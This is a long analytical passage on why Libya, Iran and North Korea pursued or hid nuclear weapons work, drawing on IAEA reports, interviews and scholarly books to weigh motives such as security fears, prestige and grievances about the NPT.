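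Libya ratified the NPT because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying a research reactor. By then Gaddafi had been seeking a bomb for five years. Since Libya was not yet in the treaty when he started, he cannot have been reacting to the nuclear-weapon states breaking their promises to Libya under it. He may still have resented the treaty for allowing some states nuclear weapons and not others, but joining it did little to change his plans. Libya later asked Moscow for a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, and a plant to extract it. A senior Soviet official recalled that both sides understood the purpose to be military.

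Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake (concentrated uranium ore) and declared only 1,000 tonnes to the IAEA. Its scientists secretly experimented with separating plutonium and processing uranium. But IAEA experts who visited to help with the civilian programme found expensive equipment idle because so few people could run it.

A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, offered a way round this weakness. He sold gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium atoms drift outwards and the lighter ones, which can be used in a bomb, stay nearer the centre. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them in chains called cascades. Accounts of the first contact, in 1984, differ on whether Khan or the Libyans made the approach and which side declined, but agree that Libya could not yet have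 used the technology.

In 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear work and went back to Khan. Two years later it ordered 20 complete centrifuges of an early model, with most of the parts for another 200. The largest order was for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, priced at $100 million to $200 million. Braut-Hegghammer dates this order to 1997, while *They Will Laugh at Us* puts the payment in late 2001 or early 2002. Khan's offer also included training, installation, uranium gas and the design of a Chinese warhead.

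Khan's network let a government with money and almost no industry order most of a weapons programme from abroad. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the network arranged for foreign companies to make the parts and for others to ship them to Libya. The motors, magnets and bases came from different suppliers. Reuters, which obtained a later IAEA report, said the network had operated in 12 countries and had also smuggled weapon designs to Iran and North Korea.

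### What the inspectors found

By 2002 Libya had one working cascade of nine centrifuges and two unfinished cascades of 19 and 64. It ran two successful tests that year, both without uranium gas in the machines. It had received three cylinders of the gas in 2000 and 2001. IAEA samples showed that two held natural uranium and the third held depleted uranium, which contains even less of the type needed for a bomb.

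Libya could not easily have made more gas itself. In 1984 it had ordered a plant to process its yellowcake, but most of the equipment did not arrive until 1994, and Libyan officials said the section for making an essential intermediate compound never came. They told inspectors that their earlier experiments had produced none of the gas. They also said they had done nothing with the warhead design. In August 2004 the IAEA still wanted more information, including from the design's supplier, before it would confirm this.

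Libya had still clearly breached safeguards. In March 2004 the IAEA's Board reported its non-compliance to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended the government for correcting it. A critic of selective enforcement might point to this gentle treatment of a state that had bought a warhead design, although Libya was by then opening its sites and handing over its equipment. The IAEA closed its investigation in September 2008. Libya had not disclosed all its dealings with Khan, but the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that the omissions did not suggest that it had tried to keep a weapons capability.

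IAEA inspectors estimated that in late 2003 Libya was three or four years from starting its enrichment plant. Braut-Hegghammer is more sceptical. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she draws on her book *Unclear Physics* to describe projects that collapsed one after another, mostly because the Libyan state was too weak to run them.

Whether Gaddafi knew this matters for judging his motive, because he would have had little to lose by giving up a programme he knew was hopeless. Some Libyan officials told her that there had never been much of a programme and that Libya had done well out of the deal. Others, including Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's last director, Matuq Muhammad Matuq, thought Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. She considers their estimate unrealistic, but they may have believed it. Gaddafi was still paying for deliveries in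 2003, which is hard to explain if he thought they were useless.

### Prestige, Israel and the American threat

According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Gaddafi originally wanted the bomb to lead the Arab world and to gain "strategic parity" with Israel, so that Arab armies could attack it without fearing its nuclear weapons. The second motive resembles Saddam Hussein's plan for a long war on the Golan Heights, but there is no known recording of Gaddafi explaining such a plan. Israel did not threaten Libya directly, and the two countries share no border.

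In 2004 Gaddafi said that he and his colleagues had not at first considered where or against whom they might use a bomb, and that "all that was important was to build the bomb." He had just disarmed and had good reason to make his old ambitions sound harmless. But the remark fits his conduct in the 1970s, when he tried to buy a finished weapon from almost anyone who had one and spent heavily on equipment without training people to use it. A government preparing to use a bomb in a particular war would probably have worried more about how to deliver it.

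On 15 April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in reply to an attack on a West Berlin nightclub that had killed two Americans. Afterwards Gaddafi said that the Arabs "must possess the atomic bomb to defend themselves". In 1990 he said that if Libya had missiles that could reach New York, the United States and others would no longer think of attacking. Unlike his account of the 1970s, these statements named an enemy and a use. (The missiles Libya admitted to in 2003 were Scuds, which could not have crossed the Mediterranean at its widest, let alone the Atlantic.)

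The 1986 strikes affected Gaddafi's rhetoric sooner than Libya's nuclear progress. Officials later described the nuclear project as "dwindling" in the 1980s, and Libya did not decide to revive it until nine years after the strikes. Tighter export controls explain part of the delay, because Libya kept trying to buy equipment and suppliers kept refusing. By the time of the revival, Gaddafi also had more to fear. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing all 259 people on board. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents, and in 1992 the UN imposed sanctions to make Libya hand them over. Gaddafi also faced an attempted military coup, an Islamist uprising and an assassination attempt in the 1990s.

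Gaddafi's government was divided. Reformers wanted to end Libya's isolation and doubted that a bomb would solve its problems. Peck, citing *Unclear Physics*, reports that officials had come to see nuclear weapons as a "passive deterrent unable to yield positive results". Military leaders and the so-called revolutionaries argued that any compromise with the West would leave the regime exposed. Some officials also allegedly made money from the black-market purchases. He let both sides proceed, and Libya bought centrifuges in case its attempts at reconciliation failed.

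Much of this account rests on interviews that Braut-Hegghammer held with Libyan officials after the renunciation. The interviews are the source for the claims that the 1986 strikes strengthened the regime's commitment to a bomb, that Libya offered to give up the programme before the UN sanctions of 1992 and met a cool response, and that officials then feared Washington would try to overthrow them. Her interview with Saif al-Islam is also evidence for his father's fears in 2003. These men still served Gaddafi or lived under him, and it suited them to describe the programme as defensive and giving it up as wise. *Unclear Physics* also draws on archives, according to the Wilson Center, but researchers have nothing for Libya like the captured Iraqi recordings, and nobody knows what became of most government files after 2011. Gaddafi's statements of 1986 and 1990 date from the time, but he made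 them in public.

There is less evidence for a fairness grievance. When Gaddafi called for an Arab bomb, he argued that it was needed for defence and did not mention equal rights under the treaty. He complained that Western governments denied nuclear weapons to some states while quietly accepting Israel's, but the examples Braut-Hegghammer gives date from after 2003. He may well have believed this all along, but if so, the belief did not stop him from giving up his programme while Israel kept its weapons.

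### What had changed by 2003

Libya allows a comparison that Iraq does not, because the same ruler first pursued a bomb and then renounced it. The treaty's rules and Israel's exemption stayed the same throughout, while the pressure on Libya and the promises it received changed several times. *They Will Laugh at Us* traces Libya's response to each change.

| Date | Pressure or promise | Libya's response |
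|---|---|---|
| April 1986 | American air strikes | Continued the programme and hid more of it |
| 1992–93 | UN sanctions over Lockerbie | Kept the suspects; decided in 1995 to revive the nuclear programme |
| August 1998 | Offer to lift UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the suspects; American sanctions to remain until it gave up its weapons programmes | Surrendered the suspects in April 1999, opened secret talks and kept buying |
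| After September 2001 | President George W. Bush threatened, through Algeria's president, to destroy the weapons himself | Helped against terrorism but expanded the nuclear programme |
| Early 2003 | Approach of war in Iraq, which the United States invaded on 20 March | Offered to discuss its weapons shortly before the invasion, but went on denying for months afterwards that it had a nuclear weapons programme |
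| October 2003 | Seizure of centrifuge parts, which Britain and the United States kept secret | Admitted inspectors but still concealed most nuclear work |
| November 2003 | Recording of Khan and Matuq; friendly message from Bush | Revealed the nuclear programme in early December |
| Mid-December 2003 | Capture of Saddam Hussein | Asked for a delay, then announced the renunciation on 19 December |

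Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, credited the war in Iraq with persuading Gaddafi to give up the programme. During the 2004 election campaign, Cheney stressed that Gaddafi had announced his decision five days after American soldiers captured Saddam. The capture cannot have produced the decision, because Libyan officials had already shown the visiting experts their uranium gas and warhead design. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the capture nearly wrecked the deal. Gaddafi hesitated, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to persuade him to go ahead in a half-hour telephone call.

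The invasion of Iraq is harder to rule out as a motive. Libyan officials said that they had opened the talks before it began, but in March 2003 it was already widely expected. That month Gaddafi told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that nobody could say whether Libya would be a target. Libya's earlier purchases are better evidence that intimidation alone doesn't explain the decision. The American threat grew sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Libya responded by buying more nuclear equipment.

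A rival explanation gives most of the credit to sanctions and diplomacy. Ray Takeyh, a Middle East specialist whose analysis the Center for American Progress published, took this view, and Kraglund also lists sanctions ahead of the exposure of Khan's network and the Lockerbie talks. Sanctions did damage the economy. Libya pumped half as much oil in 2003 as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce had no job. But Libya had expanded its nuclear purchases during years of sanctions. The offer of August 1998 made a difference because it attached separate rewards to Lockerbie and to the weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time. After Lockerbie, the remaining reward had to come from Washington. Bowen, in a study quoted in *They Will Laugh at Us*, wrote that "only the United States had in its gift what the Libyans most sought", meaning an end to American sanctions and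 a return to normal relations.

*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that Libya had lacked a promise it could believe. Gaddafi feared that the Americans would use a confession as grounds for war, as they had used Iraq's supposed weapons. He told his foreign minister that "they will laugh at us and document that we have WMD". Britain and the United States eased this fear partly by saying nothing in public when they stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, in October 2003. They removed the containers and told the Libyans in private. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had convinced his father of their good faith.

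The seizure can also be read another way, because it showed the Libyans that Western intelligence had penetrated their supply network, which made denial increasingly useless and future deliveries doubtful. It made holding out less attractive and confessing less risky, and the available accounts are not good enough to separate the two effects. Most come from American officials, who had an interest in presenting their own diplomacy as decisive, or from Saif al-Islam. A Libyan transcript of the November meeting, which British journalists found after the regime fell, gives some support to both readings. In it, the CIA's Stephen Kappes remarks that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have taken the evidence to the UN, and then returns to the subject of better relations.

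Threats, sanctions and reassurance probably all contributed to Libya's decision to give up the programme, and reassurance probably determined the timing. None of these explanations involves a fairer treaty. In the accounts of the talks, the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, and neither side seems to have proposed equal rules or Israeli disarmament. This is strong evidence that by 2003 regime survival mattered more to Libya than either of those goals. It is weaker evidence about Gaddafi's motives in 1970, because he may have begun the programme for prestige and later kept it for protection.

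### A poor reward

Libya gained from disarming. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Libya won a seat on the Security Council the following year. But Gaddafi had already said in December 2004 that Europe, the United States and Japan "did not really repay Libya". He said that Iranian and North Korean officials had asked him what he had received and why, in that case, they should follow him. He thought Libya should have received, among other things, a security guarantee, conventional weapons and help with civilian nuclear technology.

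When Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, many felt cheated and humiliated. The economic gains had disappointed them, and they resented being second-class participants in international meetings. They also disliked the suggestion that Libya had given in for fear of sharing Iraq's fate. In 2009 the government refused to let a Russian aircraft land to collect 5.2 kilograms of enriched uranium. The dispute seems to have arisen partly because New York had not let Gaddafi pitch his tent outside the UN. The next year, when the United States did not invite Libya to a summit on nuclear security, he called it a "blunder".

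Libya made these complaints about status and broken promises while it was keeping its own word. They concerned the 2003 bargain more than the NPT. A ruler can evidently disarm to survive and then feel insulted by his treatment, so states that want others to disarm have a reason to take such grievances seriously, even if they did not cause the original violation.

In 2011 a revolt broke out against Gaddafi, and air strikes by the United States, Britain and other NATO members helped to overthrow him. Britain and Libya had promised in a joint letter in June 2006 not to use force against each other, but the United States had given no written guarantee. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, President Barack Obama and his advisers hardly mentioned the 2003 deal when they debated the intervention, and were thinking instead about a threatened massacre. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members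 had worried that Iran might conclude it needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) had held up Libya as a model of changing a regime's behaviour without changing the regime, but the regime fell less than eight years after the deal.

In March 2011, during the fighting in Libya, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear facilities "like a child, who is glad to be given a chocolate". He also said, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, that the surrender had wounded the Libyan people's pride, so he objected to the humiliation of disarming as well as the danger. A North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said the same month that Libya's disarmament had turned out to be "a mode of aggression". In 2016 North Korea's state news agency said that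 Saddam and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their programmes.

Both governments were defending choices they had already made. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device in 2006, so Gaddafi's fall in 2011 cannot explain why it built one, though it may well have made disarmament harder to argue for. The comparison also depends on Gaddafi having a weapon to threaten NATO with, which is doubtful given the state of his programme in 2003, even with another eight years of work. But a government deciding whether to disarm can doubt that a bomb would have saved him and still see that the promises he received did not protect him.

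## Why did Iran hide nuclear work from inspectors?

Iran's leaders returned to nuclear work during their war with Iraq (1980–88), after Iraq had attacked their soldiers with poison gas and other governments had done little about it. In the late 1990s they approved a plan to build nuclear weapons, if the documents Israel seized in 2018 are genuine. They stopped most of that work in 2003 but kept their uranium enrichment program. Iran has complained about the NPT's unfairness more than Iraq or Libya did, but its best-known complaints came after its secret sites were exposed in 2002. An older grievance, that nobody enforced the ban on chemical weapons when Iranians were the victims, probably did influence the decision to resume nuclear work.

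### Gas attacks and the return to nuclear work

The shah started Iran's nuclear programme in 1974. Ayatollah Khomeini, who considered nuclear weapons contrary to Islam, cut it back after the 1979 revolution. Farago recounts in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that Khomeini froze German and French reactor contracts and cancelled an agreement for fuel from Eurodif, the European enrichment consortium. Many nuclear scientists left the country.

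Some of his colleagues disagreed. Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti, the head of the judiciary, reportedly told his aides three months after the revolution that Iran needed nuclear weapons because its ambitions in the region had not changed. A former energy adviser to the shah recalled that one of Khomeini's advisers told him in May 1979 that it was his duty to build the bomb. Both stories are second-hand or from memory, and neither man got his way. But they suggest that a few officials wanted a weapon before Iraq invaded in September 1980, more for power than out of fear.

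Six days after Iraq invaded Iran, the UN Security Council called on both countries to stop using force, without naming Iraq as the aggressor. An Iranian paper published by Iran Watch (2006) still cited that resolution a quarter of a century later. *An IAEA Conversation with Rafsanjani* (Hibbs, 2011) dates Iraq's first chemical attack on Iran to 1983. Iraq had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, but the Soviet Union and France kept arming Iraq, and from 1984 the United States worked to block arms sales to Iran. Iranians also feared that Iraq would put chemical warheads on the missiles it was firing at their cities. After reports of the March 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, the number of Iranian volunteers fell by a third from about 300,000.

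Iran resumed its nuclear work during its war with Iraq. In 1984 it asked the German company Kraftwerk Union to finish the reactors at Bushehr, and the next year it opened a doctoral programme in nuclear science and appealed to exiled scientists to return. A. Q. Khan, who later supplied Libya, visited secretly in 1986 and 1987. Farago reports that he sold Iran centrifuge designs and 400 centrifuges, and that Pakistan agreed to train Iranian scientists to run them.

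In mid-1988, with Iran losing ground, the Revolutionary Guard commander Mohsen Rezaei wrote to Khomeini that Iran could win only with more men, more money and new arms, including atomic weapons. The letter is one of the few known private documents from the time. Rezaei was asking for weapons to win a war, not just to deter an attack. But he may have been trying to show that victory was impossible by listing things Iran could not get. The Iran specialist Shahram Chubin believes the letter persuaded Khomeini to accept a ceasefire that July.

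### What Rafsanjani admitted

Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament during the Iran-Iraq War and president from 1989 to 1997. In October 1988 he told the Revolutionary Guards that chemical and biological weapons had proved "very decisive" and that "all the moral teachings of the world are not very effective" once a war becomes serious. The same year he urged a group of followers to obtain chemical, biological and radioactive weapons for defence and attack.

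In February 2004 he met Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, in Tehran and, Hibbs reports, nearly wept as he described seeing the victims of a gas attack. He spoke of the world's silence afterwards, and a participant in the IAEA's dealings with Iran took him to mean that the Iranian state's existence had been at stake. Hibbs thinks the attacks led Iran to consider how to respond to such weapons in future, and that somebody then ordered research with military uses. Hibbs knew of no document showing that the order came from the top.

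Rafsanjani was more direct in an October 2015 interview with an Iranian nuclear magazine. The Jordan Times quotes him as saying that Iran had wanted "that possibility for the day that the enemy might use a nuclear weapon", but "it never became real". In a longer translation in The Tower, he says Iran never abandoned the idea of turning to weapons if a certain threat arose, but "did not have a plan to do this".

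Rafsanjani's account of the motive is believable, partly because it contradicted the official line that Iran had never considered a weapon. Iraq did have a secret nuclear weapons programme by then, so the fear of a nuclear attack was justified. But he spoke weeks before the IAEA was due to report on Iran's past weapons work, and that fear is about the most forgivable reason a government can give. His claim that the idea came to nothing is much harder to accept.

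### Undeclared enrichment and weapons research

In August 2002 an exile group exposed two secret sites: an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. Enrichment is legal if declared, so Iran was in breach because it had kept the work secret. In October 2003 it gave the IAEA what it described as a full account. Four months later its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, said Iran had other research that it had not reported and did not think it had to. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that Rouhani's statement did not match the October declaration.

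The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concludes that Iran ran "a coordinated effort" on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Information from member states and the agency's own inquiries indicated that the work began in the late 1980s at the Physics Research Centre. In the early 2000s, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led it under the name the AMAD Plan. The IAEA examined 12 areas of work, most of them related to an implosion device, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a core of highly enriched uranium until a chain reaction starts.

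The explosives in an implosion-type nuclear device have to go off at almost exactly the same moment. Iran developed detonators that could fire within a millionth of a second of one another, and told the IAEA that their purpose was to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. In 2014 it supplied a list of five accidents. The IAEA found that they did not fit the dates of the detonator project and were unrelated to it. Seventeen months later Iran listed six more accidents, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. The IAEA accepted that such detonators have growing civilian and conventional military uses.

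Iran's explanation for a building at the Parchin military complex was weaker. Satellite images supported reports that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylinder there, apparently a chamber for explosive tests. Iran said it had only ever used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. When the IAEA took samples in September 2015, it found none of the traces that long-term storage would have left. By then the cylinder was gone, and Iran had refurbished the building, demolished five structures nearby and scraped the surrounding ground.

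The IAEA also concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete. Documents from member states described a project in 2002 and 2003 to fit a spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. Inspectors confirmed that two of the workshops named in those documents existed.

Iran denied that there had been a coordinated programme or an AMAD Plan, although it confirmed much of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved. According to Hibbs, Iran was willing to discuss some of the evidence until about 2008, and only later insisted that all of it was forged.

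The IAEA judged that the work had not gone beyond studying feasibility and acquiring some relevant skills. It found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons work, or that it had done any such work after 2009. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* objects that on most of the 12 issues the agency merely repeated its evidence from 2011, because Iran had disclosed so little. The assessment is therefore a minimum estimate of what Iran did, and material from inside Iran later suggested that it was too cautious.

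### The archive Israel seized

In early 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 files on CDs. Israeli officials estimate that this was a fifth of Iran's nuclear archive. Israel gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, and showed parts to researchers and journalists.

*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes a briefing that a Harvard team received in Israel in January 2019. The team acknowledges that it saw only what Israeli officials selected, that none of its members read Farsi or specialised in authenticating documents, and that it could not rule out that the rest of the archive contained evidence in Iran's favour. It still found the case that the archive was real "convincing", because the documents were so detailed and fitted what was already public. Its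 members disagreed about the 2015 nuclear deal, so a shared political aim does not explain their verdict. Iran's mission to the UN called it "laughably absurd" to think that Iran would leave such papers in a warehouse.

*The Iranian Nuclear Archive* (2019) gives a second reading. This joint memo by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that had opposed the deal, calls the weapons effort of the early 2000s "substantial" and "rapidly advancing". The IAEA was more reserved. On 1 May 2018, the day after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed the seizure, IAEA (2018) only restated the conclusions of the agency's 2015 report. The agency was still reviewing the documents when the Harvard team published.

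| Question | IAEA, December 2015 | Seized documents, as Israel presented them |
|---|---|---|
| What was the aim? | Activities "relevant to" a nuclear explosive device | Five weapons of 10 kilotons each and an underground test |
| Who approved it? | Not stated | A committee of senior officials, in the late 1990s |
| How far did it get? | Feasibility and scientific studies | A finished design and preparations to manufacture; almost no working centrifuges |
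| How much foreign help? | One expert | More than a dozen experts, and several foreign weapon designs |
| What happened after 2003? | Some activities, without co-ordination | Co-ordinated research on remaining gaps, part of it under civilian cover |

The approval is most useful as evidence of motive. Arnold and colleagues report that the committee at the time included President Mohammad Khatami, Rouhani and the defence minister, Ali Shamkhani, although the document they saw did not list its members. Khatami was a reformer who wanted better relations with the West. If he approved the plan, it was not a private project of hardliners or the Revolutionary Guards, and an explanation based on domestic factions is much less convincing.

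### From a weapons plan to hedging

None of the documents shown to the Harvard team explained why Iran had decided to build a weapon. The team suggested fear of Iraq, fear of the United States or Israel, and the hope that a bomb would give Iran more freedom to act aggressively, as Saddam Hussein had hoped for Iraq. Iran could still have feared Iraq in the late 1990s, a decade after the Iran-Iraq War, because UN inspections in Iraq were breaking down and the US government was publicly insisting that Saddam was still pursuing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The work on the Shahab-3 missile suggests that the planners had an enemy in mind, but it doesn't show which one, because the missile could reach both Iraq and Israel.

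Opportunity also affected when Iran decided to build a weapon. Governments usually make that decision once their scientists are nearly ready, but Iran made it with no working centrifuges and little progress on design. It had recently received a second batch of help from Khan's network and, according to one document, had set aside money to buy highly enriched uranium abroad.

In late 2003 Iran's leaders ordered a halt to the large-scale work. American intelligence agencies gave the same date in 2007, long before Israel took the archive. Publicly, Iran suspended enrichment and signed an agreement allowing stricter inspections. Kraglund attributes these steps mainly to the invasion of Iraq, and less to the threat of sanctions and a belief that the suspension would be temporary. Fear of invasion could equally have led Iran to hurry, but it probably did not because Iran had no quick way to make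 the uranium for a bomb and inspectors had just begun visiting Natanz.

Iran's later policy looked different. The Iran Primer's *The Politics of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes it as hedging. Rafsanjani's remarks about an "option" fit this description, as does Iran's careful indexing and storage of its weapons papers in 2015 and 2016. Enrichment made the option practical. Farago cites American intelligence estimates that, by the time the 2015 deal took effect, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon within a few months.

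The term fits the years after 2003 better than the years before, when Iran seems to have had an approved plan to build weapons. It also leaves the motive open, because a government might want the option for protection, prestige or bargaining. Saddam's fall removed an enemy Iran had feared in the 1980s, but it brought American troops to the border. In April 2006, a reporter asked President Bush whether his options on Iran included a nuclear strike, and he replied that "all options are on the table", a remark quoted in the Iranian paper of 2006.

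### Rights, "apartheid" and Israel

Iran's public case combined several complaints that called for different remedies. Most often, it argued that Article IV gave it an "inalienable right" to enrich uranium. In October 2003, according to IRNA, Iran's state news agency, the foreign ministry spokesman Hamid Reza Asefi said that using nuclear technology "is our right" and that other countries had to recognise it. Iran was demanding the same treatment as Japan, another non-nuclear-weapon state, which already enriched uranium. It was not challenging the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. But Iran had weakened its legal claim by hiding its nuclear work from inspectors.

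The charge of "nuclear apartheid", which President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made at the UN in September 2005, went further by attacking the division between states that control nuclear technology and states that do not. *Envoy: No decision by states can deprive Iran of nuclear right* reports that another official, Danesh-Ja'fari, complained the next month of thousands of warheads, new weapons and abandoned commitments on disarmament, then argued that nobody could justify restricting the rights of NPT members. By then Iran had been working on enrichment for nearly twenty years, and had stopped most of its weapons work two years earlier.

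Iran's complaint about Israel is older than its secret programme. In 1974 the shah's government proposed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, an idea the Islamic Republic later took up. Israel's exemption could therefore have influenced the secret decisions, unlike the speeches of 2005, which came later. But Israel is also Iran's enemy, so Iran would make the same complaint out of fear. There is no known private record, like the Saddam tapes, that would show whether fear or a sense of unfairness mattered more.

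The dates call for some caution because Iranian officials may have resented the treaty for years before they said so in English to a foreign audience, and the exposure of their nuclear work gave them a new reason to talk about rights. But nothing in Rafsanjani's accounts of the war years suggests that he was thinking about the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. He talked about poison gas, an enemy that might use a nuclear weapon, and the world's silence.

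That silence was selective enforcement. States had agreed to ban chemical weapons in war, Iraq broke the ban repeatedly, and the great powers went on helping it. Of all Iran's grievances about unfair rules, this one is the most likely to have caused secret nuclear work, because it came early enough and Rafsanjani linked it to weapons at the time. But it mattered because it made Iran's leaders feel unsafe. They concluded that a treaty would not protect them, which gave them less reason to rely on the NPT. Firm action against Iraq in 1984 might have eased that fear, but equal status with the five nuclear-weapon states would not have.

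### Did suppliers force Iran into secrecy?

Iran also had a practical excuse for hiding its work. Javad Zarif, its ambassador to the UN from 2002 to 2007, argued that other countries had obstructed its peaceful programme since the early 1980s. In *Op-Ed in the New York Times by Ambassador M. Javad Zarif*, he wrote that this denial of Iran's rights had an "impact on transparency". On this view, Iran bought and built in secret because any purchase it announced would have been blocked.

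This argument has some merit. The IAEA noted Iran's complaint that sanctions had made it hard to buy equipment, and found that Iran had bought through unconnected companies to disguise the final user. The argument can also explain why Iran hid facilities from inspectors as well as suppliers, since the United States and other exporting countries sit on the IAEA's Board and would have learned of anything Iran declared. But not every setback was a denial of rights. Khomeini himself cancelled the Eurodif fuel agreement, and Kraftwerk Union refused to work at Bushehr during the war, which was reasonable given that Iraq bombed the site four times.

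The argument that Iran hid its work to get round export bans fails for the weapons research. A shortage of civilian equipment is no reason to model a nuclear explosion or redesign a missile's nose. According to Arnold and colleagues, Iran practised casting and machining bomb parts in tungsten, apparently because uranium would have left traces that inspectors could detect. The archive documents also describe a uranium supply and centrifuges for the weapons project that were kept separate from the national atomic energy organisation. Iran would not have needed these just to get round an export ban. Even if the archive were forged, the argument would not explain the computer models that the IAEA described in 2015.

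The deal that Iran signed in July 2015 with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany gives some idea of what it valued. Iran accepted tighter limits than other treaty members for ten to fifteen years, along with intrusive inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. Israel kept its weapons, and the five gave up none of theirs. Iran did insist on continuing to enrich uranium on its own soil, and under the deal it would be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state once the limits expired. So its negotiators evidently cared about equality with countries like Japan but could accept inequality with the United States. Their insistence on enrichment is harder to interpret, because Iran would have refused to give it up whether it was defending a right or keeping open the option of a bomb.

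## Why did North Korea leave the treaty?

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal that June and revived it in January 2003. The 1993 and 2003 announcements each came within about two weeks of an IAEA resolution against North Korea. Both times the government complained first of American threats and then that inspectors had taken America's side. It said almost nothing about the treaty allowing five states to have nuclear weapons. In talks it asked the United States for a promise not to attack, power stations, oil and normal relations. Nobody has published private records of its leaders comparable to Saddam Hussein's tapes, so the evidence of its motives is what the government said to outsiders, what it did and which offers it accepted.

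### Accession and the delayed safeguards agreement

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. In a defence of the withdrawal, its state news agency, KCNA (2003), said the country had joined to remove the American nuclear threat and to get nuclear power. The government had tried to buy light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, from Canada, Sweden and France, and blamed its failure on American-led export controls. The Soviet Union offered to help only if North Korea entered the treaty and accepted inspections, much as it had with Libya ten years earlier. The two governments then agreed on three reactors, but the project got no further than a survey of the site.

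A new member of the treaty has 18 months to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. North Korea signed on 30 January 1992, more than four years late. According to KCNA, before signing it wanted the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea, give a legally binding security guarantee and accept simultaneous inspections. It got part of what it wanted. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, and in December South Korea's president declared that his country had none. On 7 January 1992 the two allies cancelled Team Spirit, their large annual military exercise, and on 22 January, eight days before the North signed, American officials held high-level talks with it.

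This sequence suggests that nearby American weapons were a real concern, since North Korea made a concession after Washington acted. It also shows that North Korea bargained with the United States over a duty it already owed to every other treaty member.

### Plutonium that did not match the records

North Korea gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material in May 1992, and inspections began the same month. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from fuel used in a small experimental reactor at Yongbyon. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match.

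The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes two mismatches that emerged from July 1992 onward. North Korea's plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste did not match each other. The agency told North Korea that it could not rule out more plutonium, "grams or kilograms". Experts cited by Farago in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* estimated that the country had enough for one or two weapons.

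The inspectors wanted samples from two places at Yongbyon that they believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 they had visited one of them, which appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, and later learned that it had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them back, saying that both sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from another country.

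On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, requested access under the rules for special inspections, which can go beyond the places a state has declared. The International Peace Institute (2010) notes that the agency had not used this part of the safeguards agreement before. Its Board backed Blix on 25 February. North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors, because Team Spirit had resumed and the country was in a "state of the semi-war". Two days later it announced it would leave the NPT.

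North Korea later offered a technical defence, which its UN ambassador circulated to the treaty's members. *Letter Dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995) argues that the IAEA used an average for all the fuel, when the plutonium had come from damaged rods with a different history. It also says the waste looked wrong because scientists had poured a solution from a plutonium experiment into the tank in 1975. Neither explanation is absurd. Inspectors could have tested both with samples from the waste sites and full operating records, but North Korea refused the samples and never produced adequate records. The letter also dates the country's first plutonium experiment to ten years before it joined the treaty.

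### Suspension, freeze and collapse

North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June 1993, after the required three months' notice. On 11 June, after talks in New York, it suspended the decision for, as it later put it, "as long as it deemed necessary". In return, the United States promised to respect its sovereignty and not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, against it. The IAEA was still demanding to see the two sites, so the American promise evidently mattered more to North Korea than the inspectors' conduct did.

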